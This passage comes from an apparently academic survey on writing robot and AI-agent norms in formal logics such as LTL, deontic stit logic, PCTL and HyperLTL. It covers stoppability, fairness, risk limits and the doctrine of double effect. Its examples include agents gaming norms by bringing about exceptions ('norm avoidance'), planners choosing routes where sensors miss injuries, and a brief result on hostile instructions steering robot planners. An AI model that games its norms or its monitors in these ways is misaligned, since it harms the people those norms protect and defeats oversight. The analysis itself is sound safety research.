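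In tests with hostile instructions, RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92.3 per cent to under 2.5 per cent. Ravichandran and colleagues also prove that the final plan always satisfies the formulas, but they note that this makes the robot safe only if the formulas match what the designer means by safety. RoboGuard uses a language model to decide what counts as a danger in each new situation, whereas in most systems for norms a person decides in advance which states count as, for example, "injured". No expert checks RoboGuard's formulas before the robot acts on them.

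*LabGuard* (2026) similarly turns written laboratory rules, such as which chemicals must not come into contact, into checks that pass, modify or block a robot's next action. These checks are not LTL formulas.

### How accurate the translations are

Published accuracy figures vary widely with the task. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) gives each model a requirement and the facts that the formula may use. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, produced a formula with the right meaning in 8.3 per cent of cases, or 14.7 per cent after seeing five examples. The paper's own system reached 27.8 per cent. The examples mainly helped GPT-4o write grammatical formulas. Its most common error was to use the wrong facts or invent new ones.

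Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, are more optimistic. They tested six newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 15 requirements from real software documents, with five attempts at each, and judged the formulas by hand. They conclude that such models perform well enough without special training to help people formalise requirements. However, the sample was small, and the task was easier in one respect because the models could name the facts themselves. Both papers tested models that have since been superseded, so their results are more useful for knowing which errors to look for than for estimating how often current models make them.

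In a robot navigation benchmark, *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) found that success fell as formulas became larger, their temporal operators more deeply nested and their automata bigger. The length of the English text predicted success less consistently. *LTLGuard* (2026) can improve smaller models by forcing their output to follow the grammar of LTL and giving them relevant examples, which helped most with models that had learned little about temporal logic.

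*Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) found errors in GPT-4o's handling of requirements for aircraft systems, two of which would be serious for norms. The model treated "unless" as a simple negation instead of "until a condition occurs". Under that reading, "do not enter the ward unless you have disinfected your hands" could become G (¬disinfected → ¬ward). A robot that disinfects at step 2 and enters at step 3 would then be in breach, because "disinfected" holds only at step 2. The model also replaced an "if … then" with "and". The same error would turn "keep the door locked at night" into G (night ∧ locked), which nobody can obey because it requires permanent night.

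Errors like these are easy to catch with a few test traces if someone knows what the rule is supposed to mean, but its wording does not always make that clear. Arnold and Scheutz argue in *Understanding the spirit of a norm* that rigid interpretation often misses the point of a norm, so even a faithful translation can lead an agent to do the wrong thing.

### Extracting the exceptions

Written rules also tend to leave out exceptions that everyone takes for granted. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) addresses this gap with a learning agent whose advisers judge its conduct on behalf of different stakeholders. Instead of using LTL, the advisers weigh arguments for and against applying a norm in the current situation. A program extracts these arguments from data by looking for reasons that suspend a norm and further reasons that reinstate it. For instance,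 an ambulance's siren might suspend a speed limit, and the absence of an emergency might reinstate it.

An agent can also exploit exceptions by bringing about the circumstances that suspend its norms. Alcaraz uses the term "norm avoidance" for this and other ways of gaming norms. Pac-Man may have been a mild case, since he got trapped more often when being forced to eat one ghost lifted the ban on eating others.

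## A logic of what a policy ought to do

*Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2022) combines "ought" with probabilities. LTL formulas contain no "ought", and the deontic logic used to supervise Pac-Man has no probabilities. In the paper's logic, expected act utilitarianism, an agent in an MDP ought to bring about whatever all its best actions guarantee, where the best actions are those with the highest expected value. The agent's duties therefore follow from its rewards, and nobody has to write them as rules.

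### Seeing to it

The logic is a stit logic, where "stit" is short for "sees to it that". *Algorithmic Ethics* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2021), an earlier paper on self-driving cars, distinguishes four statements. A car *will* change lanes, perhaps because it skids. It *can* change lanes, whether or not it does. It *sees to it* that it changes lanes if it ensures this by its own action. And it *ought* to change lanes, although it may fail to.

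Stit logic represents time as a tree. Each branching point is a moment, and each complete branch is a history. An action is the set of histories that remain possible once the agent has taken it. An agent sees to it that A if A is true on every history in its action. The skidding car changed lanes, but it did not see to it that it changed lanes, because its action also left open histories in which it stayed in its lane.

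The philosopher John Horty added obligations to this framework in *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001). In older deontic logics, "it ought to be that p" is true if p holds in all the best possible worlds. Bartha (2002), reviewing the book, explains why this definition fails for actions. Suppose you can bet 5 dollars on a coin toss, double or nothing. In the best worlds you bet and win, so it ought to be that you bet, yet most people would see no obligation to gamble.

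Horty compares actions instead of worlds. One action dominates another if it is at least as good in all circumstances and better in some. If there are finitely many actions, an agent ought to see to it that A when every undominated action guarantees A. If you can either bet on a coin landing heads or keep your money, betting is better if the coin lands heads and keeping the money is better if it lands tails. Neither action dominates the other, so you have no obligation either way.

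This verdict does not depend on the probabilities. If the coin landed heads 90 per cent of the time, betting would be worth 9 dollars on average, compared with 5 for keeping the money, but neither action would dominate the other.

### When an obligation is true

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas replace dominance with expected value. The value of an action K at a moment m is

Q(K) = Σ Pr(m′ | m) · (R(m′) + γ max Q(K′)),

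where the sum covers the moments m′ that can follow, R(m′) is the reward there and the maximum covers the actions K′ available at m′. This is the usual value of an action in an MDP, so the logic and the MDP have the same optimal actions. The obligation operator ⊗ then has this truth condition:

⊗[α cstit: A] is true at m if and only if K ⊆ |A|ₘ for every optimal action K.

Here α is the agent, "cstit" is the version of "sees to it that" described above, and |A|ₘ is the set of histories through m on which A is true.

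A can include a probability. The logic takes such statements from probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), where P≥0.9(F delivered) means that "delivered" eventually holds with a probability of at least 0.9.

Suppose that a hospital robot has to bring medicine to another floor and can take the lift or the ramp:

| Action | Outcome | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | medicine arrives on time | 0.9 | 10 |
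| Lift | lift gets stuck, medicine never arrives | 0.1 | 0 |
| Ramp | medicine arrives late | 1 | 6 |

The lift is worth 9 on average and the ramp is worth 6, so the lift is the only optimal action. The robot therefore ought to see to it that the medicine arrives on time with a probability of at least 0.9, although it cannot guarantee an on-time delivery. If the robot takes the ramp, this obligation still holds and the robot has violated it. If it takes the lift and gets stuck, it has still fulfilled the obligation.

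The formula F delivered is true on both likely histories and false only on the one in which the lift gets stuck. But the robot has no obligation to see to it that the medicine arrives, because its only optimal action does not guarantee delivery. Taking the ramp would guarantee it, but the robot ought not to take the ramp. Someone who disagrees with this result has to assign different values to the outcomes. If late delivery were worth 9.5, the ramp would be optimal and the robot ought to guarantee delivery. If it were worth exactly 9, both actions would be optimal and the robot would be permitted to take either.

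Unless actions tie for best, the logic leaves little room for permission. When one action is best, the agent ought to bring about everything that action guarantees, and every other action is forbidden. Whatever is true regardless of what the agent does is also obligatory. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas give the example of a trivial obligation to start from the starting state.

Obligations cannot conflict, because an optimal action would have to guarantee both A and not-A. Kasenberg and Scheutz's vacuum cleaner, with its conflicting norms about broken glass, would be obliged only to do whatever is best on balance. Two agents' obligations cannot conflict either. Bartha criticises Horty's framework for giving each history a single value for everyone, which leaves no room for conflicts between individual and collective welfare. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's logic also gives each history a single value.

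The values are also correct only if the probabilities are. If the lift really worked only half the time, it would be worth 5, and the robot ought to take the ramp even if its designers believed otherwise. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021) instead bases obligations on the probabilities the agent believes. Under this logic, a robot that believes the lift works 90 per cent of the time ought to take it, even if the lift really works only half the time.

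### Finding out which obligations a robot has

A program can check whether an agent has an obligation to ensure A. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas first compute the optimal actions by value iteration. For each of these actions, they build a copy of the MDP in which it is the only option at the first step, and use a standard model checker to test whether A holds in that copy. The agent has the obligation if A holds in every copy.

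This procedure fixes only the agent's first action, so A has to hold whatever the agent does afterwards. In one test, an agent starts beside two walls, with a cliff on one side of the grid, and each move succeeds with probability 0.7. The program computed that the agent ought to reach the square away from the cliff with a probability of at least 0.6. The first move alone achieves this. But few interesting obligations depend only on the first move, so Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended the logic to whole policies. In the extended logic, an agent has an obligation if following its optimal policy makes the formula true.

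Checking an obligation takes little time even for large models. Abbas, Shea-Blymyer and Shrestha (2024), in *Adapting to Ethical and Social Norms in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested obligations on a model of a cart that balances a pole, with 50,000 states and over three million transitions. Their seven reported times are all between 20 and 25 seconds per formula.

Knowing which obligations to check is harder. Even short formulas can yield more than 100,000 candidate obligations, most of them trivial. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas built a tool that learns from a designer's ratings which obligations are interesting. In a pilot study, four graduate students rated how interesting they found obligations, giving the tool's suggestions an average of 66 out of 100 and randomly chosen obligations an average of 13. The study did not test whether the tool helps designers find mistakes.

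### Duties after a violation

Abbas and colleagues also checked a contrary-to-duty obligation. A drone ought to reach a checkpoint with a probability of at least 0.7, but if it flies north, it ought to return to its starting point with a probability of at least 0.6. They forced the drone north and confirmed that the second obligation held from where it ended up. This obligation still applies because the program evaluates it at a new moment, after the violation.

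This requires a moment between the violation and the new duty. If the agent chooses whether to kill and whether to do it gently in a single step, there is no such moment, and the logic needs a conditional operator for "ought to, given that". *Algorithmic Ethics* uses one from Horty's logic, but the 2022 paper leaves adding one to future work.

Duties can also change without a violation. If you ought to visit an ill relative today or tomorrow and do not go today, you ought to go tomorrow. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas proved such patterns for Horty's logic in 2021. They also formalised part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for self-driving cars proposed by Intel, and derived from it that a car may help to bring about an accident. Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner cannot derive such consequences from a set of duties.

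### Changing a policy to meet a duty

The drone's main task is to carry biohazardous material to a hospital. It earns 10 points at the hospital and loses 1 point in every other cell, so it takes the shortest route, which leads past a playground. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.7 and otherwise in one of the other three directions. Abbas and colleagues want the drone to stay out of the playground with probability at least 0.75, which requires a route almost twice as long.

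Both methods start from the optimal policy and adjust its action probabilities in small steps, using two gradients. One gradient gives the changes that most increase the probability of avoiding the playground, and the other gives those that most increase the expected reward. The first method follows the average of the two, which raised the probability to almost 1 but reduced the expected reward from 142 to below 110. The second method follows the probability gradient until the probability reaches 0.75, then the reward gradient until it falls below 0.75, and keeps alternating. It kept the probability near 0.75 and the reward at almost 120. Because the probability oscillates around the threshold, a designer has to stop at a step where it is high enough.

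Both methods took roughly 90 seconds to converge. Abbas and colleagues conclude that a robot could adapt to new obligations while in use, though they call for more comprehensive experiments.

Makarova and Abbas take a different approach to the same problem, improving a policy one state at a time. Their basic constraint is P≥λ(φ U ψ), and the algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with a policy that meets the constraint.
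2. Compute the probability x of satisfying φ U ψ from each state under the current policy.
3. In a state s, compute Σ P(s′ | s, a) · x(s′) for each action a, and keep the actions for which this is at least λ. If no policy can satisfy φ U ψ from s, keep them all.
4. Switch to the remaining action with the highest expected reward if it is better than the current one.
5. Repeat for all states until nothing changes.

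The paper states a theorem that the algorithm always ends at a constrained local maximum. This is a policy that meets the constraint and can't be improved by changing the action in any single state without violating the constraint. A policy that differs in several states may still be much better.

The published test in step 3 is too weak to guarantee this, because it combines a new action with the probabilities of the old policy. Suppose the hospital robot must disinfect its hands with probability at least 0.85, and its dispenser works with probability 0.9 and otherwise breaks for good. The robot also earns a reward for every step in the corridor, where it can charge its battery. Its current policy is to try the dispenser, so x is 0.9 in the corridor. Waiting leads back to the corridor, so its value is also 0.9 and it passes the test. Since waiting earns more, the robot switches to it and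 then waits forever, which reduces the probability of disinfecting to 0.

In other cases the test is too strict, because it applies the threshold in every state although the constraint concerns only the start. If the robot enters a storeroom in only one run in a hundred, nothing it does there can lower the overall probability by more than 0.01, but the algorithm may still reject a profitable action there. Recomputing the probability from the start before accepting each change would solve both problems.

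Makarova and Abbas tested the algorithm on two MDPs, with four and six states, which are small enough to compare all policies. It found the best policy on the smaller one. On the larger one, where the policy had to reach a certain state with a probability of at least 0.3, it stopped at a local maximum with a value of 26.03, while the best policy had a value of 78.71. Occasional random choices among the permitted actions can help it escape local maxima. However, when the robot had to reach a goal without first entering a hazard, at most 42 of 100 runs found the best policy. All reported running times are below 0.2 seconds, but examples this small give little evidence of how the method would scale.

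### Compared with LTL

Makarova and Abbas use PCTL, which avoids building the product of the MDP and an automaton. That product can be very large for LTL formulas. But PCTL allows only one temporal operator directly inside each probability operator. It can require P≥0.9(F delivered) and P≥0.9(¬ward U disinfected) separately, but this guarantees only a probability of at least 0.8 that both hold. An LTL planner can maximise the probability that both hold directly. Neither logic can express everything the other can.

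Without the automaton, there is also no built-in memory of what the agent has already done. Makarova and Abbas consider only policies that always take the same action in a given state, so the designer may have to add "has disinfected" to the state by hand for a rule like the one about disinfecting before entering the ward.

### Where the duties come from

Duties derived from a value function inherit its errors. The drone's original rewards mistakenly give it no reason to avoid the playground, and its optimal policy does not meet the constraint. If that policy is the only optimal one, then by the definition of ⊗ the drone ought to see to it that its probability of staying out of the playground is below 0.75.

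Even when the values are correct, the logic does not distinguish duty from prudence. If locking the door is the best action because of burglars, the logic makes it obligatory, even in a town with no rule requiring it.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's 2022 paper answers this objection only partly and indirectly. They argue that rewards already embed ethical and social values and that deriving obligations makes these values explicit. For example, a designer who expects a nurse robot to help patients might discover that it also ought to speed away afterwards with a probability of at least 0.4, and could then correct the rewards. They add that expected act utilitarianism, despite its name, is not committed to a particular ethical theory. These arguments are a good defence of the logic as a tool for inspecting robots. But a derived "obligation" is then only something that the robot's rewards favour,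 and a person still has to judge whether the robot ought to do it.

The reply does not cover duties that a designer imposes against the rewards, like the drone's duty to avoid the playground. For these, Makarova and Abbas assume a second, implicit reward function whose optimal policies are those that fulfil the duty. The agent then maximises its ordinary reward among these policies. Nobody specifies the second function, and Makarova and Abbas suspect that for some PCTL formulas it could not be defined by rewards on single states. One would then have to assign values to whole histories, using a logical formula to decide which values they get. They acknowledge that this is circular and seems to make the second function unnecessary, although stit logic is supposed to derive duties from values. They also note that their theorem and its proof do not use the stit part of the logic. The algorithm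 needs only the PCTL formula and its threshold, both of which a designer has to supply.

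## Ethical requirements that LTL cannot state

A system here is an agent together with its policy and surroundings, and its traces are the courses of events it can produce. The system satisfies an LTL formula exactly when every trace does. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, write this as T ⊆ P, where T is the set of the system's traces and P is the set of traces that satisfy the formula.

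It follows that a system that satisfies a formula still satisfies it after losing some of its traces, and that if two systems satisfy a formula, so does a merged system that can behave like either of them. LTL therefore cannot express a requirement that a system can stop meeting by losing traces, or one that two systems meet separately but not when merged.

LTL cannot state confidentiality, for example. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so an observer learns nothing about the secret. If only the traces that output the secret bit remain, the system reveals the secret.

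### Being able to stop the robot

The requirement "a person can always stop the robot" is about what is possible, whether or not anyone ever does it, and LTL cannot state it. Suppose one robot runs until someone presses a button, then stays stopped. In a second robot, the cable to the button is cut, so it runs forever. The first robot also runs forever if nobody presses the button, so every trace of the second robot is a trace of the first. Any LTL formula that is true of the first robot is therefore true of the second, although people can stop only the first. This proof is adapted from Gordon's Cambridge lectures.

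Two systems can have exactly the same traces and still differ in what is possible, as an example in lecture notes from ENS Paris-Saclay shows. The example can be adapted to two robots. For the first, someone decides after start-up whether to stop it. For the second, a random event during start-up determines whether it will stop. Both robots sometimes stop and sometimes keep running, but once start-up has determined that the second will keep running, nobody can stop it.

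Computation tree logic (CTL) can express the requirement that it always remain possible for the robot to stop, because it evaluates formulas at a state from which many continuations branch off. EF stopped means that "stopped" eventually holds on at least one continuation, and AG φ means that φ holds at every state the system can reach, so the requirement is written AG EF stopped. This formula is also true if the robot stops only when its battery dies. Expressing that a person brings about the stop requires something like stit logic.

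The best defence of LTL here comes from Leslie Lamport. In *Proving Possibility Properties*, Lamport (1998) agrees that linear-time logic cannot express "always possible", but in a comment on the paper he argues that nobody wants such a property from a system. For example, it is possible to withdraw money from a cash machine without an account if a meteorite hits the machine. Customers want the machine to pay out whenever they press the right buttons. For the robot, the equivalent requirement is G (pressed → X stopped), which is an ordinary LTL formula.

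The robot with the cut cable violates this formula as soon as someone presses the button. A robot that locks the button away satisfies it, because nobody can press the button. The designer can prevent this by adding G within_reach. Lamport points out that "this action is always available" is a safety property, so LTL can express it.

These two formulas are enough for an emergency button on the robot's back. If stopping the robot takes several steps, such as fetching a nurse who has the key, the designer needs to know in which states those steps can still succeed. A CTL model checker can find these states, and the designer can then label them "stoppable" and require G stoppable.

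However, the labels are valid for only one environment. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved a similar result for rewards in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, with the example instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state". For any known environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies as such an instruction does, but no single reward does so in every environment unless the instruction does not really depend on what is possible. In the hospital, a new lock on one door can make the "stoppable" labels wrong even though the norm has not changed. A robot learning in an unfamiliar building starts with no such labels.

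### Treating equal cases equally

Suppose each trace covers one patient's call for pain relief. One robot always responds to urgent calls within five minutes, and another always takes half an hour, so each treats equally urgent patients alike. A third robot that sometimes behaves like the first and sometimes like the second treats equally urgent patients differently. It still satisfies every LTL formula that both of the others satisfy, such as "every urgent call gets a response within an hour", because each of its traces could have come from one of them.

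CTL does not help, because it too considers only one path at a time, as *A Temporal Logic for Hyperproperties* (2013) points out. HyperLTL, from *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014), adds "for all traces" (∀π) and "for some trace" (∃π) to LTL and marks each fact with the trace it belongs to. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, gives a formula from computer security that requires the same output whenever the input is the same. Adapted to the patients, it becomes

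∀π ∀π′ ((urgent_π ↔ urgent_π′) → G (helped_π ↔ helped_π′)).

This compares urgency only at the start, so the robot would have to go on treating two patients alike even if one of them got worse. Putting G in front of the comparison of urgency would be too lenient, since a difference on Friday would excuse unequal treatment on Monday. Weak "until" avoids both problems:

∀π ∀π′ ((helped_π ↔ helped_π′) W ¬(urgent_π ↔ urgent_π′)).

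The robot now has to treat the two patients alike until their urgency first differs.

An ordinary trace formula, without quantifiers, can still compare two traces if two copies of the system run side by side, because the pair becomes a single trace of the combined system. *CertiFair* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2022) uses this idea to check neural networks that make decisions such as granting credit. It treats two applicants as similar if each of their features differs by no more than a chosen tolerance. It joins two copies of the network into one that receives both applicants, then uses an existing verification program to search for a similar pair with different decisions.

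This works well for requirements that compare a fixed number of traces, if the designer has a model that can run twice. Running it twice squares the number of states, so 1,000 states become a million. The method doesn't help a monitor that watches one robot with one patient, or a learning agent that receives its penalties within a single episode. According to Finkbeiner, each switch between "for all" and "for some" in a HyperLTL formula adds another exponential to the complexity of model checking.

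Agents can also learn to satisfy HyperLTL formulas, but training does not guarantee that they will. *HypRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) turns such formulas into rewards by measuring how far a group of traces is from satisfying them. In one test, two agents had to reach their goals on a grid without colliding. The trained agents had no collisions on two of the four maps, but averaged 0.25 and 0.53 collisions on the others. A shield prevented all collisions, although the shielded agents needed more steps on three of the maps.

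### Keeping a risk below a limit

A hospital might accept a robot only if its risk of injuring someone is below one in a thousand. Suppose a robot injures someone in one run out of 2,000, which is within the limit. An LTL formula that is true of all this robot's traces is also true of a trace with an injury. The formula is therefore true of a second robot that produces only that trace and injures someone every time, so no LTL formula can accept the first robot and reject the second. Clarkson and Schneider make the same point about average response times, since whether one slow response is acceptable depends on how long all the others take.

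PCTL, which Makarova and Abbas use in place of LTL, can include a probability limit in the formula, as in P<0.001(F injured). Any recurring risk, however small, adds up to certainty over an endless run, so the limit must apply to a fixed number of steps. For the next 1,000 steps, the formula is P<0.001(F≤1000 injured). A robot with a one-in-a-million risk per step stays just below this limit over 1,000 steps but would exceed it over 1,001.

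A limit is a different requirement from maximising the chance of obeying G ¬injured. In an invented example, a robot can wait or deliver medicine by one of two routes:

| Option | Risk of injury | Chance of delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Wait in the storeroom | 0 | 0 |
| Service corridor | 0.0004 | 0.97 |
| Main corridor | 0.004 | 0.99 |

A planner that maximises the chance of injuring nobody waits in the storeroom. One that maximises the chance of delivery within the limit takes the service corridor. If only the main corridor were available, the first planner would take it because nothing better exists, whereas the second would find no acceptable option.

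Defenders of LTL can keep their formula and put a probability limit around it, as in P≥0.999(G ¬injured). Existing tools support this, including the model checker PRISM, whose manual page *Non-probabilistic Properties* mentions a probability operator that accepts LTL formulas. This approach is enough when the requirement is a single probability limit on the whole run.

Putting a probability bound on an LTL formula limits the risk as measured at the start, but cannot require the risk to stay below that limit at every moment. Suppose a robot has a probability of 0.0009 of entering a room where it is certain to injure someone, and is otherwise harmless. Its risk at the start is below 0.001, but once it enters the room, the risk is 1. PCTL can rule out this robot by nesting one probability bound inside another: P≥1(G P<0.001(F injured)).

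Penalties are a poorer substitute for a limit. Skalse and Abate consider an objective that first requires one reward to reach a threshold and then maximises another. Apart from trivial cases, no single reward on states and actions ranks all policies as this objective does. They require the full ranking to match because a learner in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly.

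A limit on the total risk also doesn't specify who bears it. The robot might average one injury in 2,000 runs while exposing patients in one ward to ten times the risk of patients in another. PCTL cannot compare probabilities across independent runs, so *HyperPCTL* (Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour, 2018) extends it to do so. A formula in the extended logic can require the probability of injury to be the same from any two states labelled "arrival". *Fairness Under Composition* (2018) uses a less rigid standard, under which two people's chances of a decision may differ by at most a number that measures how different their cases are.

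Combining these features makes checking much harder. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism* (Ábrahám, Bartocci and colleagues, 2020) extended HyperPCTL to MDPs and proved that no algorithm can check all its formulas. Checking becomes possible if policies use neither memory nor randomness, so the designer again has to build into the states any memory that a norm needs. *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes* (2020) presents a similar logic and approximate methods for checking it.

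### Harm done, allowed and intended

One of the vacuum cleaner's norms was not to injure humans or allow them to be injured. The formula for this norm checks only whether a human is injured, so it doesn't distinguish doing harm from allowing it. Many people consider doing harm worse, but a trace may not show which happened.

Suppose a robot stands still in a corridor and a patient falls. In one hospital, the robot is blocking the handrail, and the patient would not have fallen if it had not been there. In another, the patient would have fallen anyway, but the robot could have caught them. If the labels record only that the robot stood still and that the patient fell, the two traces are identical, so no LTL formula over those labels can distinguish the two cases. A designer can add a label such as "robot_caused_fall", which an LTL formula can then forbid. But someone must first determine whether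 the robot caused the fall in every state where the label might hold.

Intentions are harder still to find in a trace. They are central to the doctrine of double effect, a principle about actions that have both good and bad effects. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, wrote a program that allows such an action if it meets four conditions:

1. The action is not forbidden.
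2. Its total utility up to a chosen time exceeds a threshold.
3. The agent intends at least one good effect and no bad ones.
4. No bad effect is a means to a good one.

They add that the agent should wish it did not have to act at all, but they leave this condition out of the program because it requires difficult reasoning about alternatives.

The program needs more than temporal operators. Its logic has separate operators for what an agent knows, believes, desires, intends and ought to do. Axioms describe how events change the world, and a utility function rates the effects. Another operator states that one effect is a means to another. To test this, the program deletes every statement that mentions the people or things involved in the earlier effect. If the later effect then no longer occurs, the earlier one was a means to it.

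Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested the program on two trolley problems. In both, a runaway trolley will kill two people unless the agent intervenes. In the first, the agent can divert the trolley to a side track, where it will kill a third person. In the second, the agent can push a third person in front of it. The program allows diverting the trolley but not pushing the person, and the two cases differ only in condition 4. Diverting the trolley would save the two even if no one were on the side track, but in the second case nothing would stop the trolley without the person to push.

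They describe the test for means as far from perfect, and it becomes less intuitive when the good and bad effects involve the same things. For example, a drug might give a patient a rash on Monday and cure them on Tuesday. The test deletes every statement about the patient, including the cure, so it can count the rash as a means to the cure.

An LTL formula could tell the trolley cases apart, because diverting and pushing are different actions. In another of Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's examples, two self-driving cars have the same utilities and options, and each has to hit either a human or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one of them has learned to like killing dogs and intends to kill this one. The doctrine of double effect forbids that car's action and allows the other's. The two traces can be identical, in which case no LTL formula can distinguish them.

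A designer can make intentions part of the state and forbid the label "intends_harm". This is practical for a planner with an explicit goal, because anyone can read the goal, but an agent trained only to maximise a reward has no separate record of what it intends. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord object to deriving intentions from utilities, since most people would value winning a million dollars but do not intend to win it. They consider it impossible to verify a black box, and if the system reports its own intentions, the verifier has to trust the report.

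A better reply is that a bad intention usually shows in other situations. The car that likes killing dogs will also hit one when it could have avoided it, and that trace violates the formula G (avoidable → ¬hit_dog). Testing a policy in many situations can therefore catch much of what worries people about intentions. Only an intention that never affects what the agent does escapes, and it is debatable whether such an intention matters in a machine.

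The 2017 program cannot handle uncertainty, which is a serious gap for agents in an MDP. *Strength Factors* (2017) adds degrees of uncertainty to a related logic. In *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019) report that the same calculus has also been used to model virtue ethics and *akrasia* (acting against one's own moral principles). They note that automated reasoning about ethics has different requirements from temporal reasoning.

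### Deciding what counts as injured, rude or consented

Mathematically, a labelling function can assign any facts to any state, but deciding whether someone is injured, a remark is rude or a patient has consented requires medical, social and moral judgement. LTL formulas are evaluated on the labels these judgements produce, so a guarantee that a formula holds does not show that the labels are correct.

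When sensors supply the labels, the guarantee can differ greatly from the real risk. Suppose a planner keeps the probability of the label "injured" just below 0.001, but the sensors detect only one injury in five. The real risk can then be almost 0.005. False alarms also add up over time. If they occur once per thousand steps on average, a harmless robot has a 63 per cent chance of violating G ¬injured within 1,000 steps.

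The form of the norm determines how much damage a sensor error does. Under ¬ward W disinfected, a single false reading of "disinfected" permits the robot to enter the ward at any later time. If the sensor misses a real disinfection, the robot only has to repeat it.

A planner can also favour places where the labels are wrong. Suppose one corridor carries a 0.2 per cent risk of injury and its cameras record every injury. Another carries a 1 per cent risk, but its cameras record only one injury in ten, so the label appears with a probability of 0.1 per cent. A planner that minimises the recorded risk picks the second corridor, which is five times as dangerous.

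Defenders can answer that the model should include sensor errors so that a planner can take them into account. This works if someone can measure the errors by comparing the labels with the truth. A doctor can check injury labels by examining a sample of patients, but there may be no agreed truth about rudeness, and a better camera will not settle whether interrupting a phone call was rude.

If people disagree about a label, the same trace can satisfy a norm under one person's labelling and violate it under another's. A cautious designer can try to satisfy everyone by making the robot avoid whatever anyone considers rude and treat a patient only after something that everyone accepts as consent. Each additional opinion leaves the robot fewer options. If one person considers it rude to interrupt a phone call and another considers it rude not to mention the broken glass on the floor, the robot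 has no acceptable option.

More expressive logics have the same problem. The designer must still define what counts as stopped for a CTL formula, which calls are equally urgent for a HyperLTL formula, and what counts as an injury for a PCTL formula. In Khedr and Shoukry's method, the designer decides how much two applicants may differ and still count as similar. If the tolerance for postcodes is zero, a network can reject one applicant and accept another who differs only in living across the street, in another postcode, and the verifier will find no violation.

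The strongest reply is that every rule depends on such judgements, including statutes and rules in plain English. A labelling function at least lets others inspect them, as lawyers could inspect the definition of a safe distance in traffic. Constitutive norms can also define "injured" or "consented" in terms of facts that a machine can measure. This makes the labels consistent and open to criticism, but they can still be wrong. For example, if "consented" is defined as pressing a green button, a confused patient who presses it will be labelled as having consented.
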